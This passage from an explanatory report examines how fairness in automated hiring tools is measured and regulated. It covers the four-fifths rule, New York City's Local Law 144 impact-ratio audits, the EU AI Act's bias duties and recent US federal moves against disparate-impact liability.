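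The guideline has exceptions for cases where the ratio is misleading. If an employer hires six of 20 men and four of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would make the rates equal. Agencies may disregard a gap based on such small numbers. If a large employer hires 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83, but agencies may still count the gap as adverse impact because chance would almost never produce it.

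The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. An employer that accepts 90% of men and 75% of women passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

### Why a low ratio doesn't prove discrimination

The EEOC's *Select Issues*, an archived guidance document on hiring algorithms, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". In its example, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 black applicants pass a personality test that an algorithm scores. The pass rates are 60% and 30%. Their ratio is 0.5, which is below four-fifths and could be evidence of discrimination. The employer may be responsible even if it bought the test from a software company.

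But Title VII allows some practices with unequal results. A complainant who claims disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group, first has to show that the practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

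The ratio therefore works much as Narayanan would like metrics to work, by prompting questions about the whole hiring process. An employer whose accurate test prompts those questions can still win the case. The hardest step is then to judge what counts as necessary, which cannot be done with a ratio.

Watkins and Chen report that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, and that one federal court refused to accept compliance with the rule as a sufficient defence. They criticise computer scientists for turning the rule into a "disparate impact" metric and building it into fairness software as if it were the legal test. The software metric divides the minority's selection rate by the majority's, whereas the guideline compares every group with the group that has the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 30% of minority applicants and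 20% of majority applicants, the metric is 1.5, which raises no concern, but under the guideline the majority's ratio is 0.67, which is below four-fifths.

Under the guideline, agencies also look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process. Suppose software passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women to the interview stage, and the interviewers hire 20 of each. The final rates are equal, so agencies would not usually act against the software. The women it rejected might reasonably feel that hiring other women did not address their complaint.

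### New York City's impact ratios

New York City went further with Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if the tool has had a bias audit by an independent auditor within the past year and the employer has given the required notices. The employer must also publish information about the audit.

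The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The combinations can show disparities that don't appear when sex and race are analyzed separately, as in this invented audit.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
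|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |
| White men | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

Compared by race alone or sex alone, every group has a selection rate of 25% and an impact ratio of 1.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.67 has to publish the figure but may keep using the tool. The city thus fixed the metric but left employers, applicants and any court that later hears a discrimination claim to decide how low a ratio is acceptable.

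*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) finds the choice of metric understandable, because an auditor can compute it from selections alone, but considers the metric a misleading test of fairness. Like statistical parity, it doesn't distinguish careful decisions from careless ones.

Many tools give scores instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer that interviews the top 20 will see only men. A critique also titled *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that neither of the two measures the city proposed for scores can reliably detect bias, because both miss differences elsewhere in the distribution.

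Even with a fixed formula, auditors have to choose what to audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether this should be the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. In the example with interviews, the tool alone has a ratio of 0.67 and the whole process has a ratio of 1.

### Whether employers comply

Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. These figures don't show how many of the others broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing audit may mean that an employer is ignoring the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

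In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), by the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. The city has promised improvements.

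### The EU's duty to look for bias

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not specify a fairness metric. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions. They must also record in their technical documentation which metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory effects.

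A provider could therefore meet the documentation duty using either the false positive share, as Amsterdam's welfare team might have done, or the false positive rate, as the city's rental team would have preferred. The documentation is for regulators, so the people the system is used on may never learn which metric the provider chose. Public bodies and some companies also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups in this assessment but doesn't require it.

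Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. As adopted, the Act applied most of its high-risk rules from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

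A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, drafts the standards. National standards bodies send experts and vote on the results. Consumer organisations and trade unions can contribute but have no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Companies know how their systems work and can afford to pay staff to attend years of meetings. Welfare claimants cannot afford this, so the cost of taking part is again a problem, on a larger scale.

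If the committee prescribes a metric for hiring tools, it will settle a moral question in a technical document, but providers will have nearly as much freedom as before if it only asks them to choose a suitable metric and record it.

### Two guides to the process

IEEE 7003-2024 is a standard for managing algorithmic bias throughout a system's life, published by the engineers' association whose ethics initiative Chatila chaired. Organisations that follow it identify the people a system could affect, check how well the data represent them, watch for changes after deployment, and record their decisions in a "bias profile". The standard doesn't select a fairness metric. It calls for considering stakeholders' interests, which is a weaker demand than letting them decide.

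The Alan Turing Institute's workbook, *AI Fairness in Practice*, explains several metrics and leaves the choice to the project team. It asks the team to name and explain its chosen criteria in a plain-language Fairness Position Statement, so that the people affected can review them. Amsterdam's public register entry omitted the metric, so it would not have met this standard. But a team can explain a bad choice honestly, and readers who object have no power to change it.

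| | Names a metric? | Requires consultation? | What the organisation must write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths guideline | Ratio of selection rates, with 0.8 as a warning level | No | Selection rates, and evidence for the test if it has adverse impact |
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratio, with no pass mark | No | Published audit results |
| EU AI Act | No | No, though its preamble encourages it | Metrics used, for regulators |
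| IEEE 7003-2024 | No | Asks organisations to identify stakeholders and consider effects on them | A bias profile |
| Turing workbook | No, it explains several | Recommends engagement | A public statement of the criteria and reasons |

Neither of the last two is law, so an organisation can ignore them unless a contract or regulator requires it to follow them.

### What a legal test adds

A law can give a metric authority that an official acting on a personal moral theory lacks. Fixing the metric in law also stops organisations from choosing whichever one makes them look best. Measured bias can depend heavily on the metric, as it did for Amsterdam's first model. If each employer could choose its own metric, applicants could not compare employers' results.

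The authority is weaker than it looks, however, because elected bodies have mostly left the choice of metric to others. Congress never voted for the 80% threshold. New York's council required an audit of disparate impact, and a city department worked out the calculations. The European Parliament voted for a duty to address bias and left the technical detail to standards bodies. Voters can influence all of these arrangements only indirectly.

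A common test also has values built into it. The US rules compare selection rates, which treats every applicant as having a claim to an equal chance until the employer gives a reason for treating some differently. Someone who thinks only qualified applicants have that claim would start with equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified applicants. Local Law 144 covers race and sex but not age or disability, so a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 50 could still have perfect impact ratios for race and sex.

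Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, imposed a broader duty without naming a metric. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. Legislators postponed the law in 2025. That December President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, criticising Colorado's on the grounds that it might force AI models to give false results. That objection rests on the view that an accurate prediction cannot be discriminatory, which is one side of the dispute about fairness.

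### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Trump's Executive Order 14281 aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability wherever possible, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel addressed employment in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race.

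Its main example is a 2009 Supreme Court case from New Haven, Connecticut. The city's fire department gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, then discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court ruled that discarding them was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

Judging employers by a ratio of selection rates carries a serious risk, because they can always improve the ratio by choosing people for their race. Congress seems to have had in mind both this risk and the risk of unjustified tests when it amended Title VII in 1991. The same act wrote in disparate-impact liability, which required employers to justify tests with unequal results, and banned race-norming, the practice of adjusting scores by race to fix those results.

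The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would make it much easier for employers to justify a test that has adverse impact. Under the Guidelines, the employer was supposed to show that the test was valid, and one common type of validation study had 34 "essential" documentation requirements. Under the opinion, selection practices are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. This would reduce the pressure to hire by race, but it would also protect tests that are merely convenient and exclude many capable people.

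The two approaches differ on why disparate impact is wrong. For the Office of Legal Counsel, unequal results matter as evidence that an employer may have discriminated on purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established this kind of liability, the Supreme Court treated the effect as a wrong in itself. The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither, which excluded many black workers. It lost even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

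The difference matters especially for software, because a model can learn from past hiring records to reject women without anyone intending it to. The EEOC has stopped investigating cases based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the agency's only Democratic commissioner, raised the growing use of AI in employment when she opposed its new enforcement plan, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

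On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to rescind the selection standards in the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The same day, it ended a 1966 requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies have misused such data to favour some groups and that the EEOC can still demand it in individual investigations. Kotagal replies that discrimination will be harder to prove without the data. Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of disparate impact in August, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.

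None of this repeals Title VII. Crowell & Moring says that the June opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Workers can bring those claims themselves, though future defendants will probably use the opinion's arguments. The Labor Department's own copy of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. New York City's law doesn't depend on the EEOC's guidelines, so employers there must still publish their impact ratios.

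If an employer's software selected 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's was 0.67 both before and after the vote. The vote changed what federal officials would do about that ratio, but not whether the women had a good complaint about the software.
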